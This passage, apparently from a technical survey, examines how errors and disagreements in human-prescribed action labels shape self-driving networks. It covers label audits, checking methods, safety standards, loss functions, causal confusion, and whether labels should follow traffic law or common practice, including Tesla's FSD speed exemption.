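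The task was to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Every version started with the same 10,000 labels from a person's driving and then received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, the human-gated version learned faster and more steadily. Ordinary DAgger became erratic in the later rounds, as the network took control more often. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the person's labels got worse because the steering seemed to lag, but they did not measure label quality.

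They also tested the networks on a real car, with simulated obstacles and a safety driver.

| Training method | Collisions | Departures from the road |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a person's driving | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

The published rates imply that each of the first two networks drove only about a kilometre. If the human-gated network covered the same distance and had a true rate of one collision per kilometre, it would still have a 37% chance of finishing without a collision. Kelly and colleagues treat the result as a reason for further testing. The method also needs a person who can recognise danger and react in time, which limits where anyone can use it safely.

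These experiments suggest that people label continuous controls poorly when they can't feel the result. They are weaker evidence that people choose poorly from a list of actions. The drone pilots found it easy to choose left or right but hard to judge how much to turn, so a list with only "continue", "slow" and "stop" probably avoids much of that difficulty. Annotators who can pause a clip also don't have to react in real time. But they still have to judge when an action should begin, and starting it late changes how hard the car has to brake.

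### Error rates in driving datasets

Dataset developers rarely publish error rates for prescribed actions. Most audits concern object labels, usually boxes around road users, so their figures may not apply to prescribed actions.

In *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022), Kang, Arechiga and colleagues examined data labelled by leading commercial vendors. They found errors in 32 of 46 scenes from a public Lyft dataset. The annotators had missed some moving vehicles within 20 metres of the car. In a private dataset, they checked one 15-second scene exhaustively and found 24 objects that the annotators had missed. The paper doesn't give the number of correctly labelled objects in that scene, so its error rate can't be calculated.

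Several later audits examined KITTI, an older German dataset that is still widely used. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), Penquitt, Klees and colleagues found that at least 18% of its pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) describes correcting 97 KITTI images by hand, which added 430 boxes and removed 41, raising the total from 566 to 955. Almost all the added boxes marked cars, mostly ones that were distant, partly hidden or cut off by the edge of the image.

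The largest of these audits shows how much the result depends on what counts as an error. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had several people in turn mark every object they could find in KITTI and in Cityscapes, another collection of street scenes. At least 11 people then judged what each object was. The loose count below includes every object that more than half of them recognised. The strict count requires 80% agreement and a height of at least 40 pixels. All figures are percentages of the original number of labels.

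| Dataset and count | Missing boxes | Misplaced boxes | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, loose | 57.4% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| KITTI, strict | 2.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Cityscapes, loose | 8.4% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Cityscapes, strict | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

Many of KITTI's missing boxes were not annotators' mistakes. The original dataset has "don't care" regions, where annotators did not have to label individual objects, but the new audit counted everything inside them, so the 57.4% includes objects that annotators were allowed to skip. The strict figure is probably closer to the share of clear, important objects that annotators overlooked, though it also leaves out small, distant pedestrians who might matter when a car is moving fast.

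Experts who reviewed 600 KITTI images estimated that the original labels missed 41.5% of all visible objects and that the new labels still missed 11.6%.

None of these percentages measures the error rate of prescribed actions. An annotator can miss ten parked cars and still correctly choose "continue", or draw every box perfectly and apply a red arrow to the wrong lane. The audits also don't show how often annotators miss stop signs, let alone how often they misjudge whether a sign applies, because KITTI's classes are all road users, apart from a miscellaneous one, and Kang and colleagues looked for cars, trucks, pedestrians and motorcycles.

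To measure errors in prescribed actions, a team would need to have experts relabel a sample of clips under the original guideline, then separate mistakes from cases the guideline leaves open. The adjudication of CoLT-Drive came close to this, but its published results don't separate the two.

### Checking the labels

Repeated labelling reduces random error well. If three annotators choose between two actions and each independently makes a mistake on 5% of clips, a majority vote is wrong on only 0.7%. Training can also average out some of the random errors that remain. Laskey and colleagues simulated a simple navigation task in which each label had a 30% chance of being replaced by a random one. The learner still approached the expert's performance, though it needed more data.

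When annotators share a misunderstanding, adding more votes can make the majority label more likely to be wrong. Suppose 60% of annotators wrongly believe that the driver in the New York clip may turn right on red. A majority vote among three annotators will be wrong 65% of the time, and a vote among eleven will be wrong 75% of the time.

Companies can also mix in test items, which are clips with known answers, and retrain or remove annotators who often get them wrong. This catches carelessness. It also catches mistakes about local rules, provided the person who wrote the answers knows those rules. If that person shares the misunderstanding, the test penalises the annotators who are right. Randomly chosen test items also include few unusual cases. If folded signs on school buses appear in one clip in a thousand, 200 test items have only an 18% chance of including one. Karpathy's examples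 would make better test items than an ordinary stop sign on a pole.

An expert audit can check parts of the guideline that test items don't cover, but experts are too expensive to check everything. If an expert checks 500 randomly chosen labels and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 0.6%, or 6,000 wrong labels in a million. Experts also miss things. In the data that Kang and colleagues examined, both the annotators and the company's own auditors missed a motorcycle close to the car that was visible for less than a second between other vehicles.

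Reviewers who check a proposed label may also accept it too readily. In the 2026 audit, Penquitt and colleagues compared answers from people who did and didn't see a suggested class. The suggestion clearly influenced answers about kitchen objects in a dataset of everyday scenes, but had little or no effect in KITTI. Suggestions probably matter more when the answer is uncertain. Choosing an action is often less certain than recognising a car, so this is a concern for schemes like Xiaomi's, in which people correct machine-drafted labels.

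Software can help experts decide where to look for mistakes. Kang and colleagues' program, Fixy, starts with objects that a separate network detects in lidar data (distance measurements from laser pulses). It then looks for those that have no human label but keep a plausible size and speed from one moment to the next. In the scene with 24 missed objects, 18 were among Fixy's top ten suggestions for each type of object. Fixy also found the motorcycle. In the Lyft data, 69% of its top ten suggestions were real errors, compared with 32% to 39% for simpler hand-written checks. *AutoVDC* (2025) describes a vision-language model that consistently flagged 39 real errors in KITTI test data, including vans labelled as cars and boxes around completely hidden objects.

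In the 2025 pedestrian audit, Penquitt and colleagues found that even the best error-finding methods missed up to 66% of the errors. The 2026 audit reports that methods that had performed well on artificial errors did poorly on real ones. One likely reason is that researchers usually create artificial errors by changing labels at random, while real errors cluster on small, hidden or ambiguous objects, which are also hard for a network.

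For prescribed actions, the simplest version of this check would flag labels that a trained network gives a low probability. If the network gives "stop" a probability of 0.01, that label has a loss of 4.6, and the clip goes to the top of the list. The check fails badly when most annotators make the same mistake and the network learns it. Suppose most annotators wrongly choose "stop" when a school bus's stop sign is folded, and the network learns to give "stop" a probability of 0.97 in those clips. The wrong labels then have a loss of only 0.03 and are not flagged. If one annotator correctly chose "continue", that label has a loss of at least 3.5, and the software flags it as the suspected error.

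| Check | Works best on | How a systematic error gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated labelling | Independent slips | Most annotators make the same mistake |
| Test items with known answers | Careless or untrained annotators | The answer key contains the mistake, or no item covers the case |
| Expert audit | Misread guidelines | The expert shares the misreading, or the sample contains too few examples |
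| Software that flags unlikely labels | Isolated labels that break a pattern | The network has learned the mistake as the pattern |

To find systematic errors, a team needs information that did not come from the same annotators. Fixy used lidar detections for this. For prescribed actions, a team could use the recorded action. If the label is "continue" but nearly every driver stopped at that place, the label should be reviewed. This check would produce false alarms wherever drivers often break the rule, and it would miss mistakes that drivers and annotators share. A reviewer could also examine every clip with a school bus together, because a repeated mistake is much easier to see in a group of similar clips than in a random sample.

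Splitting a question into smaller ones can show where a label went wrong. In the 2025 audit, Penquitt and colleagues replaced "Is the object a pedestrian?" with two questions, whether it was a real human and what the person was doing. This reduced ambiguity but raised the average labelling time for each box from 38 to 57 seconds. A stop-sign label could be split in a similar way, by asking separately whether there is a sign, whether it is active and whether it applies to the car's route.

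Penquitt and colleagues warn that poor-quality relabelling may introduce more errors than it removes. Suppose 200 of 10,000 labels are wrong, and reviewers make mistakes 3% of the time. If they review every label, they will fix 194 and spoil 294 correct ones. If software first flags 400 labels, 100 of them wrong, and they review only those, they will fix 97 and spoil 9. Software that misses half the errors can therefore still be useful, as long as the team doesn't assume the unflagged labels are correct.

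### What standards and law require

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, belongs to one of two sets of international standards that deal with this kind of work. It covers the safety of AI in road vehicles and treats a dataset as something engineers must specify, design, verify, validate and maintain, like other safety-related parts of a car. Developers are expected to derive data requirements from the AI system's safety requirements and to analyse how faults in the data could make the system unsafe. For prescribed actions, this analysis would cover what happens if annotators consistently miss conditional signs. The document does not set a maximum share of wrong labels.

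The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for machine learning in general. It includes quality measures, requirements for managing data quality, and a process framework with guidance on labelling training data. A company can use it to organise its guidelines, annotator training and reviews. The series has no rules about stop signs or braking, so a company could follow the process carefully and still give annotators poor driving guidelines. The standards are voluntary unless a contract or regulation makes them binding.

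Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets binding data rules for high-risk AI systems. Developers must manage how they prepare data, including annotation and labelling, and look for possible biases and gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete, but the Act sets no numerical limit for errors. Developers must also describe their labelling procedures in the technical documentation.

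However, Article 10 does not apply directly to road vehicles. The Act exempts AI systems covered by existing vehicle approval laws from most of its requirements. It amends those laws so that the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements, including those on data, into account when it adopts certain new rules for AI safety components in vehicles. A carmaker's legal duties on annotation therefore depend on the vehicle rules.

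## How labels become driving behaviour

Even after careful checking, a large dataset contains near-identical scenes with different labels. Some of these differences are reasonable disagreements and others are mistakes, but the training program treats them alike. The car's behaviour in such scenes depends on the loss function and on the rule that turns the network's output into an action.

### When similar scenes have different labels

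Suppose a dataset has 100 almost identical images of a stop sign at an empty crossroads, and annotators labelled 90 of them "stop" and 10 "slow". The network can't tell the two groups apart, so it has to give every image the same probability of "stop", q. The average cross-entropy loss is

L(q) = −0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q)

The slope of the loss is −0.9/q + 0.1/(1 − q), which is zero when q is 0.9. The loss is 0.325 at that point, and greater confidence increases it, for example to 0.470 at q = 0.99. An ideal network therefore assigns 0.9 to "stop" and 0.1 to "slow", matching the proportions of the labels.

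Suppose a car learns from 100 labels for the same junction, of which 90 are "stop" and ten are "slow". If it always takes the most likely action, it will stop every time, and the ten "slow" labels will have no effect. If it picks actions at random in these proportions, it will roll through one time in ten, provided it decides only once per junction. If it picked again at ten separate moments on the approach, it would choose "stop" all ten times on only 35% of approaches and would otherwise switch between the two actions.

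A car that always takes the most likely action drives more steadily, but a few labels can reverse what it does. With 51 "stop" labels and 49 "slow" labels, it always stops. If two annotators switch from "stop" to "slow", it slows down without stopping every time.

Real networks only approximate these proportions, because no two images are identical. If the ten "slow" images all happen to show rain, the network may learn to roll through stop signs in the rain. A large network that trains on the same images many times can also memorise which image had which label, which makes its answers for new images hard to predict.

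### Averaging two good answers into a bad one

When the label is a number, squared error leads to the average label. Suppose there is an obstacle in the middle of the road. Half the labels send the car 2 metres to the left of it (−2) and half send it 2 metres to the right (+2). If the network outputs x, the average loss is

½(x + 2)² + ½(x − 2)² = x² + 4

If half the labels pass 2 metres to the left of an obstacle and half pass 2 metres to the right, a model trained to predict a single path with mean squared error has the lowest loss when it steers straight at the obstacle. The loss there is 4, compared with 8 for either path that avoids it. If 70% of the labels go left, the best output is 0.8 metres to the left, which may still hit the obstacle. Collecting more labels in the same proportions doesn't help.

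In *DeepDriving* (2015), Chen, Seff and colleagues argued against networks that turn an image directly into a steering angle. A driver behind a slower car may follow it, pass on the left or pass on the right, so almost identical images are paired with very different steering angles. They trained two such networks in a racing game. The first learned from over 60,000 images of an empty track and followed the lane easily. The second, trained on over 80,000 images of driving in traffic, avoided some cars but steered erratically and often hit the car in front.

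That result fits the argument but doesn't prove it. Driving in traffic is harder anyway, and the team judged the network by its typical behaviour, without measuring how often it averaged two manoeuvres. The team's own system avoided the problem by having a person settle the choice in advance. A network estimated 13 quantities, such as the distance to each lane marking, and a hand-written program tried the left lane first, then the right, and otherwise slowed down. The system drove in the game without collisions.

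*Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Rodríguez-Vidal, Porres et al., 2026) measures the effect of averaging more directly, in a closed-loop test. It describes a network trained to produce several candidate actions for the same scene, each with its own steering, throttle and brake values. When some candidates accelerated and others braked, their average was often to coast, an action not among the candidates. The paper compares ways of choosing among ten candidates in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. CARLA's driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced by a penalty for each infraction.

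| How the car gets its action | Driving score |
|---|---|
| A network that outputs one action directly | 74.99 |
| One random candidate | 75.23 |
| The average of ten candidates | 78.32 |
| The candidate closest to the others | 82.88 |

Each score is the mean of three evaluations, which typically varied by about two points. Averaging the candidates did slightly better than taking one at random, probably because the candidates in most scenes differ only by noise, which averaging reduces. Averaging does harm when the candidates split into different manoeuvres. Choosing the candidate closest to the others works like a majority vote. If three candidates brake at 3.1, 3.0 and 2.8 m/s² and two accelerate at 1.0 and 1.2 m/s², averaging gives gentle braking at 1.3 m/s², while choosing the closest candidate gives braking at 2.8 m/s².

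The network learned from a computer driver's demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show how often annotators' disagreements would produce such splits.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose the only labels are "stop" and "go", and annotators accidentally give the opposite label in a share e of cases, whatever the scene. If p is the true probability that a scene of a certain kind requires a stop, the share labelled "stop" is

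q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

With an error rate e of 0.06, scenes that never require a stop appear to require one 6% of the time, and scenes that always require a stop appear to require one 94% of the time. These errors don't affect a car that takes the most likely action. As long as e is below one half, the apparent probability that a stop is required, q, is above one half exactly when the true probability, p, is.

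However, engineers may want the car to brake well before a stop becomes the most likely requirement. If missing a necessary stop is 19 times as bad as braking needlessly, the car should brake whenever p is above 0.05. But the network learns q, which is never below 0.06, so a car that brakes whenever the network's output is above 0.05 will brake in every scene, even on an empty motorway.

Engineers could also use the formula to correct for labelling errors. A true probability of 0.05 appears as 0.104, so they could raise the threshold to 0.104. They would need to know the error rate, and it would have to be the same everywhere. If annotators made mistakes on 12% of night-time images, the car would still brake in every scene at night.

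Random labelling errors matter more when there are few examples. A single image of a rare hazard has a 6% chance of being mislabelled, but with five such images, the chance that most are mislabelled is only 0.2%. *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) describes the same problem with a driver's mistakes, which can pair the same situation with different actions and do more visible harm in smaller datasets.

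With squared error, the size of a mistake matters as well as its frequency. Suppose the correct braking in a set of similar scenes is 3 m/s², but one label in fifty is 30 because someone misplaced a decimal point. The average label is then 3.54, so the car brakes 18% too hard in all of them.

More examples of a systematic labelling error reinforce it rather than average it out. Suppose annotators label a stop sign "go" whenever leaves cover part of it. With only a few such images, the network may still stop, because the sign looks like thousands of others labelled "stop". As the number of mislabelled images grows, the network learns to treat these signs differently, and after 10,000 it has reliably learned that a stop sign partly covered by leaves means "go". If the same annotators labelled the test images, the network's test score will rise as it learns the mistake.

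The total number of wrong labels is therefore a poor predictor of how a car will drive. If a car takes the most likely action, 60,000 random errors in a million labels may have little effect on it, but a few hundred wrong labels, all on the same kind of sign, could make it run that sign every time.

### The right action for the wrong reason

A network can match correct labels and still drive badly. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that records both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on these recordings can achieve a low loss by learning to brake when the light is on. But when the network drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so nothing triggers the braking. If the dashboard is covered in the recordings, the network has to learn to brake for what is in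 the road, such as a pedestrian, and it drives better despite having less information.

They support this with results that Wang and colleagues obtained in the video game GTA V. Two identical networks learned to drive from overhead images, but only one also received the car's recent path. That network did better on stored data, with an error of 0.834 against 0.989, but worse in live driving, with an average of 6.49 collisions against 3.38. The number of collisions varied a lot, but the network that received the path also needed more than twice as many interventions. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes this pattern of low loss on stored data and poor closed-loop driving as typical of causal confusion.

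Recent motion is a strong predictor of the next label because driving actions change slowly. Suppose a car waits 30 seconds at a red light and the dataset has ten labels per second. A network that repeats the previous action will match all 300 "stop" labels and miss only the first "go". But if that network drives the car, it will keep repeating "stop" and never leave the light. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

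Prescribed actions should weaken these false links, but only where they differ from what the driver did. If the driver rolls through a stop sign and the annotator chooses "stop", the dataset pairs a moving car with a "stop" label, which discourages the model from copying the car's motion. In most scenes, though, drivers do what annotators would prescribe, so these links remain.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy also uses prescribed actions, but it needed far fewer of them than DAgger did. They train one network that can work with any combination of its inputs switched off, then find the situations where the resulting versions of the network disagree most. An expert gives the correct action for those situations, and the version that best matches the expert then drives. But as *Fighting Copycat Agents* points out, they demonstrated this only in simplified environments to which they had deliberately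 added a misleading cue.

In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) call causal confusion "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem" and prove that more data can't always remove it. In their method, a person sometimes takes over from a robot, and a small network learns the difference between the person's action and the robot's. If the network also receives the robot's intended action, it can cancel that action out and must then learn the person's whole action from scratch. They therefore withhold the robot's action from the network. Their experiments involved robots handling objects, so the results don't show how often driving networks have this problem.

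The most direct way to check whether a network is acting for the wrong reason is to change one thing in a scene and see whether its driving changes as it should. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) did this in *PlanT 2.0* with a planner that receives a list of nearby objects instead of camera images. It had learned from a computer driver and scored 92.4 on Bench2Drive, a set of short CARLA routes, compared with 97.02 for its teacher. When they moved some roadworks to the opposite lane, the planner still swerved as if the roadworks were in its own. When they removed the traffic cones but left the warning sign, it drove straight at the sign. It had learned to react to the cones, which were present at every set of roadworks in training.

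Gerstenecker and colleagues also moved the car closer to the obstacle. The planner didn't steer any more sharply, and its path led to a collision. The computer driver had always changed lanes in much the same way, so the planner had mostly memorised that path. Perfectly consistent labels can therefore cause problems if they cover too few situations. The researchers present only a few altered scenes, which show that these failures happen but not how common they are.

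The same kind of test works for spoken directions. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer (2026), in *Instructions Before Actions*, trained four driving models on recordings of drives guided by a navigation app. On drives guided by a passenger, trajectory error fell by 23% to 59%, but the models responded inconsistently to the passenger's instructions. A model can often predict a turn from the car's motion without using the instruction, so the researchers tested for this by keeping the images fixed and asking for a different legal turn.

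### Whether it helps to label the cause

One way to keep networks from learning the wrong reason for an action is to label the right one. Training with BDD-OIA's explanation labels raised scores on stored images, but the network was never tested at driving. Two closed-loop experiments in CARLA instead used labels that marked the parts of the image that mattered.

For *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded where people looked as they drove in the simulator. They added a second loss that trains the network to respond most strongly to the parts of the image where people looked. The method improved on plain imitation by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones. They note that it is not designed to stop a network from copying its previous action, because gaze shows which part of an image matters but not which moment.

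In *AutoFocus-IL*, Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) used the same recordings but replaced the gaze data with marks from a vision-language model, which picked out the objects that explained the driver's action. They also tested marks from the current frame alone, without those from the previous four frames.

| Training | Driving score, familiar routes | Driving score, new routes |
|---|---|---|
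| Plain imitation | 47.83 | 12.20 |
| Marks from the current frame only | 49.83 | 16.04 |
| Marks from the current and earlier frames | 62.36 | 30.17 |

Most of the full method's large gain came from adding marks from earlier frames, which make up for objects the software misses in a single frame. Marking the relevant objects in the current frame contributed little. Each score comes from only 20 drives.

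The team also added icons to the images, like de Haan's dashboard light, to show the previous steering, throttle and braking. With these icons, the score on familiar routes fell from 62.36 to 44.73, though the marks still helped. Marking the right objects evidently doesn't stop a network from also using a misleading cue.

The evidence for written reasons is weaker because it comes from stored data. In *WorkDrive*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on different sets of labels to predict paths through roadworks. Two AI models, GPT-5.2 (an older OpenAI model) and the open-weight Qwen3-VL-32B, wrote the reasons and chose the actions. Both received a list of detected objects, such as cones and barriers. Prediction errors are in pixels because the dataset gives each path as positions in the image.

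| Training labels | Average error (pixels) | Predicted paths that hit something |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 12.10 | 14.66% |
| Path and Qwen's reasons | 12.03 | 13.51% |
| Path and GPT-5.2's reasons | 11.87 | 12.34% |
| Path, Qwen's reasons and actions | 11.58 | 8.39% |
| Path, GPT-5.2's reasons and actions | 11.01 | 11.49% |

The reasons alone barely reduced the error, and Qwen's gave no improvement without the list of objects. Adding a named action, such as "steer left", helped more. GPT-5.2's full labels brought the predicted paths closer to the driver's, but Qwen's led to fewer collisions. The model never controlled a car, so the experiment can't show which version would get through roadworks more safely.

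It is also unclear whether hindsight makes these labels worse. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer collected instructions given before each manoeuvre, and four people later annotated the same videos. Training the same model on each set would answer the question, but they have not yet reported that comparison.

### The same network under different labelling rules

The ideal experiment would train two copies of a network on human-prescribed actions, one with correct labels and one with a known share of wrong labels, and then let both drive. The closest closed-loop experiments instead change the labelling rule, and they use computer-generated or recorded actions rather than human-prescribed ones.

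*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a computer driver as teachers for the same network. The original version knew the exact position and speed of every road user in the simulator, even those the network's sensors could not detect. It braked for pedestrians hidden behind vans, much like an annotator who has already watched the rest of the clip. It also drove with very small safety margins because it knew exactly how everyone was moving.

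The team changed the rules so that the teacher ignored road users outside the camera's view, braked for visible hazards nearby, slowed at night and in heavy rain, and left more room when turning across traffic. They then collected the same amount of data on the same roads.

| Teacher | Longest6 v2 (routes of about 2 km) | Bench2Drive (routes of about 150 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 22.51 | 83.56 |
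| Revised rules | 34.05 | 84.94 |

The network drove better than before even though the teacher did not, so the best driver is not necessarily the best source of labels. This is good evidence that labels should depend only on what the network can detect. The gain is much larger on the long routes, where the car has more chances to make a mistake and the penalties multiply together.

But the revised teacher was both less informed and more cautious, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two changes. The teacher also drove the car during data collection, so revising it changed the scenes in the dataset as well as the actions.

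*Lao Siji* (2026) reports a test in which a system drove better with fewer labels. Its developers adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, to drive through reconstructions of recorded scenes. Removing one block of imitation examples raised the driving score by 0.033 (interval 0.014 to 0.054). Training for longer on stored data produced the lowest open-loop error in its group of variants, but it also added the most scenes that scored zero because the car was at fault.

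According to the paper, in situations the driver never entered, the recorded action belongs to a different position and moment in the traffic. In those situations, the final version of *Lao Siji* takes only the position within the lane from the recording. A person could in principle prescribe an action for the new situation, but the DAgger experiments suggest that people do this poorly for continuous controls.

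The closed-loop test is also flawed because its other road users replay their recorded movements without reacting to the tested car, and its scoring ignores traffic lights. A car that stops correctly at a red light but sets off slightly late can be hit from behind by a replayed car, so copying the driver's stops exactly brought no clear benefit in this test.

### Changing behaviour without changing a label

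Engineers can also change how a car drives by choosing which scenes it learns from and how much each one counts. Suppose 95 of 100 recorded drivers roll through a certain stop sign and five stop completely. The network gives "stop" a probability of 0.05, and a car that takes the likeliest action rolls through. If the engineers repeat each full stop w times, the probability becomes

q′ = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

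With w at 20, the five examples of stopping become 100, compared with 95 of rolling, so q′ is 0.51. The car now always stops, although no label has changed. Multiplying the loss for those five examples by 20 has the same effect on average. Developers can also choose the clips they want the car to copy, as Tesla did with full stops at stop signs.

Giving some training examples extra weight changes the action a network is taught only where similar scenes have different labels. If every image of a red light is labelled "stop", repeating those images leaves the proportion of "stop" labels among them at 100%, though a network with limited capacity or training time may learn that label better.

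Weighting also magnifies labelling mistakes. Suppose engineers give every "stop" label a weight of 20 because stops are rare, and a random 6% of scenes that don't require a stop are wrongly labelled "stop". The network will then give "stop" a probability of 0.56 in any scene that doesn't require one. Even a car that takes the most likely action will brake unnecessarily. A team needs to check a rare action's labels with particular care before weighting them heavily.

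One way to limit this is to give more weight to labels known to be reliable. *Beyond Planning* (2026) trains a network on both the car's motion and the recorded controls. It gives the recorded braking and throttle little weight while the car is moving, because they were recorded too infrequently to be accurate. It gives them more weight during sustained emergency braking, when the labels are clean, and no weight in examples of recovery from a mistake.

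The choice of scenes can matter as much as the labels. Almost 40% of *PlanT 2.0*'s training data came from Town13, the simulated town used for one of its tests. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed those scenes and repeated others to keep the dataset the same size, the score on that test fell from 28.6 to 13.4, even though the same computer driver supplied the actions in both versions. Part of the drop comes from losing practice in the test town, and part probably comes from less varied scenes.

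Developers can also add situations that good drivers rarely get into. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes disturbing the expert's steering for half a second to two seconds during data collection, so that the car drifted off course. *SAFER* (2026) deliberately used partly trained networks that drove badly in a simulator, braking late, leaving their lane and running red lights. As in DAgger, an expert program labelled every situation they reached with a good action.

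## Whether labels should follow traffic law or common practice

Suppose a labelling guideline tells annotators to choose "continue" whenever a driver rolls slowly through a stop sign at an empty crossroads. If every annotator follows it, their labels agree perfectly, and an expert who audits them against the guideline finds no mistakes. The network learns the habit reliably because the labels are consistent. Any error would be in the guideline itself, and no check on the annotators would reveal it.

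Whoever writes the guideline has to decide whether labels should follow traffic law or what drivers usually do. The answer depends largely on the situation, such as whether the driver is rolling through a stop sign at 5 km/h, driving 5 mph over the limit in traffic moving just as fast, or crossing a solid line to get past a parked truck.

### The argument for common practice

The case for custom has four steps:

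1. Other road users predict what a car will do from what cars usually do.
2. What drivers usually do departs from some written rules.
3. A car that obeys those rules strictly will therefore surprise people, and surprises cause collisions.
4. Labels should make collisions less likely, so they should follow custom where it differs from the law.

Drivers rely on habit to predict what other drivers will do, but pedestrians make predictions too. A pedestrian who steps off the kerb beside a "No Turn on Red" sign may be relying on the sign, whatever drivers usually do there. At an empty crossroads, a full stop surprises nobody, so rolling through is no safer, though it may save a few seconds.

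How far common practice departs from traffic law varies by place and time of day. An annotator who watches short clips from many cities can't measure local practice. If the guideline says only "drive as people normally do", annotators will probably fall back on their own driving habits.

How dangerous it is to surprise other drivers by obeying a traffic rule depends on the rule. Suppose a driver follows a car towards a stop sign, expects it to roll on at 5 km/h, and finds that it has stopped. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and moderate braking, the following driver needs about 2.4 metres to stop. Anyone closer than that will hit the car at walking pace or less. Human drivers often ran into the back of early self-driving test cars in California. Those collisions could support labelling by common practice, but they don't show that obeying the law was the cause, because a car that brakes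 for a shadow gets hit in the same way.

The case for following common practice is stronger in fast traffic. If the limit is 55 mph, the traffic is doing 60, and there are 20 cars per mile in each lane, nearly two cars will catch up with a car driving at the limit for every mile it travels. Each of them has to slow down or change lanes. But driving at 60 instead of 55 raises the energy of a crash by 19%. On a street with a 25 mph limit, the same extra 5 mph raises it by 44%, and the people nearby are more likely to be on foot. A guideline that allows "5 over" everywhere therefore extends a tolerance that may be sensible on a motorway to streets outside schools.

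Law and custom often agree in the case of the parked truck. Britain's Highway Code allows drivers to cross a solid white centre line, if it is safe, to pass a stationary vehicle. Many American states have a similar exception for obstructions, provided the driver gives way to oncoming traffic. An annotator who chooses "stop" only because the line is solid may be enforcing a rule stricter than the law. The difficult questions are factual ones about whether the truck is parked or waiting in a queue, and whether there is enough room to pass. A car that needs 30 metres to get round the truck at 20 km/h takes 5.4 seconds, during which an oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 75 metres.

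The final step of the argument, from fewer surprises to following custom, is incomplete because there are other ways to avoid surprising people. A car can brake earlier and more gently, so that the driver behind sees a full stop coming. People also learn what to expect from particular vehicles. American drivers know that a school bus will stop at a railway crossing even when no train is in sight. If self-driving cars become common, their behaviour will become part of the custom.

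### Tesla's case for matching traffic

Tesla makes a version of this argument in its application for European approval of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes and accelerates while a driver supervises. One requested exemption would let FSD exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to suit the surrounding traffic.

To support this, Tesla took 708 random samples from its European test cars, from moments when FSD was driving above the detected speed limit and at least one other vehicle was ahead or behind, travelling the same way. It then removed the slowest cases, which left 680. FSD was faster than the median speed of the surrounding traffic in only 12 of those.

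This evidence is weaker than it looks because the published comparison measures speed against other traffic, not against the limit. A car doing 50 in a 30 zone passes if its neighbours are doing 52. Where only one other vehicle was nearby, its speed was both the median and the maximum, and a car following at a steady distance will match that speed however far over the limit both of them are. The sample also excludes, by design, empty roads, where there is no traffic to match.

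Tesla's second reason for the exemption is that the software sometimes gets the speed limit wrong. If the limit is 50 km/h and FSD has detected 30, driving at 50 is legal. This justifies correcting a factual error but not putting custom above the law. The 680 samples don't separate detection errors from cases where FSD followed custom over the law, so they can't show how often it was actually speeding.

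### The argument for the law

The opposing argument also has four steps:

1. Anyone can check a label against a written rule, while custom has no agreed text.
2. Whoever operates the car has to answer for its breaches of the law.
3. Annotators have no authority to decide which laws a car may ignore.
4. Labels should therefore follow the law, including the exceptions it contains.

A program can check whether a car stopped by confirming from the recording that its speed reached zero. It can detect speeding almost as easily if it has the right limit. Crossing a solid line is harder to judge because the legal exceptions depend on whether the manoeuvre was necessary or safe. A rule that applies "when children are present" requires a similar judgement from the annotator. Common practice can also be checked to some extent, as Tesla does when it compares FSD with surrounding traffic, but the result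 changes with the traffic, and an empty road provides no comparison. The law is therefore easier to check than common practice, with the greatest advantage for the rolling stop and the least for the parked truck.

Driver-assistance systems complicate the claim that the operator answers for breaches, because the operator is usually the person in the driver's seat. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD on the basis that the driver remains responsible and must always stay in control. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) takes the same position. A company can therefore write a guideline that favours speeding while its customers pay the fines. This gives the company less incentive to follow the law but a stronger moral reason to do so, since drivers may not know how the labels affect their cars' driving. Drivers who choose an aggressive mode have weaker grounds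 for complaint.

A robotaxi has no driver to blame for a traffic violation. In October 2026 NHTSA opened a file on a petition about Tesla's robotaxis, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). It covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and lists one complaint, three social-media reports and no known crashes. The agency has not yet decided whether to grant the petition. But even for robotaxis, legal responsibility doesn't settle whether labels should follow traffic law or common practice, because a company could treat small fines as a running cost, as some delivery firms do with parking tickets.

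People can more easily agree that annotators should not invent their own exceptions to traffic law. If each annotator does, the labels will be inconsistent, and nobody will be able to tell afterwards which laws the car learned to ignore. This doesn't rule out exceptions that engineers write into the guideline. Engineers have no more authority to repeal a traffic law than annotators do, but they can at least state an exception precisely, test it and show it to a regulator.

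### The rolling stop that Tesla wrote down

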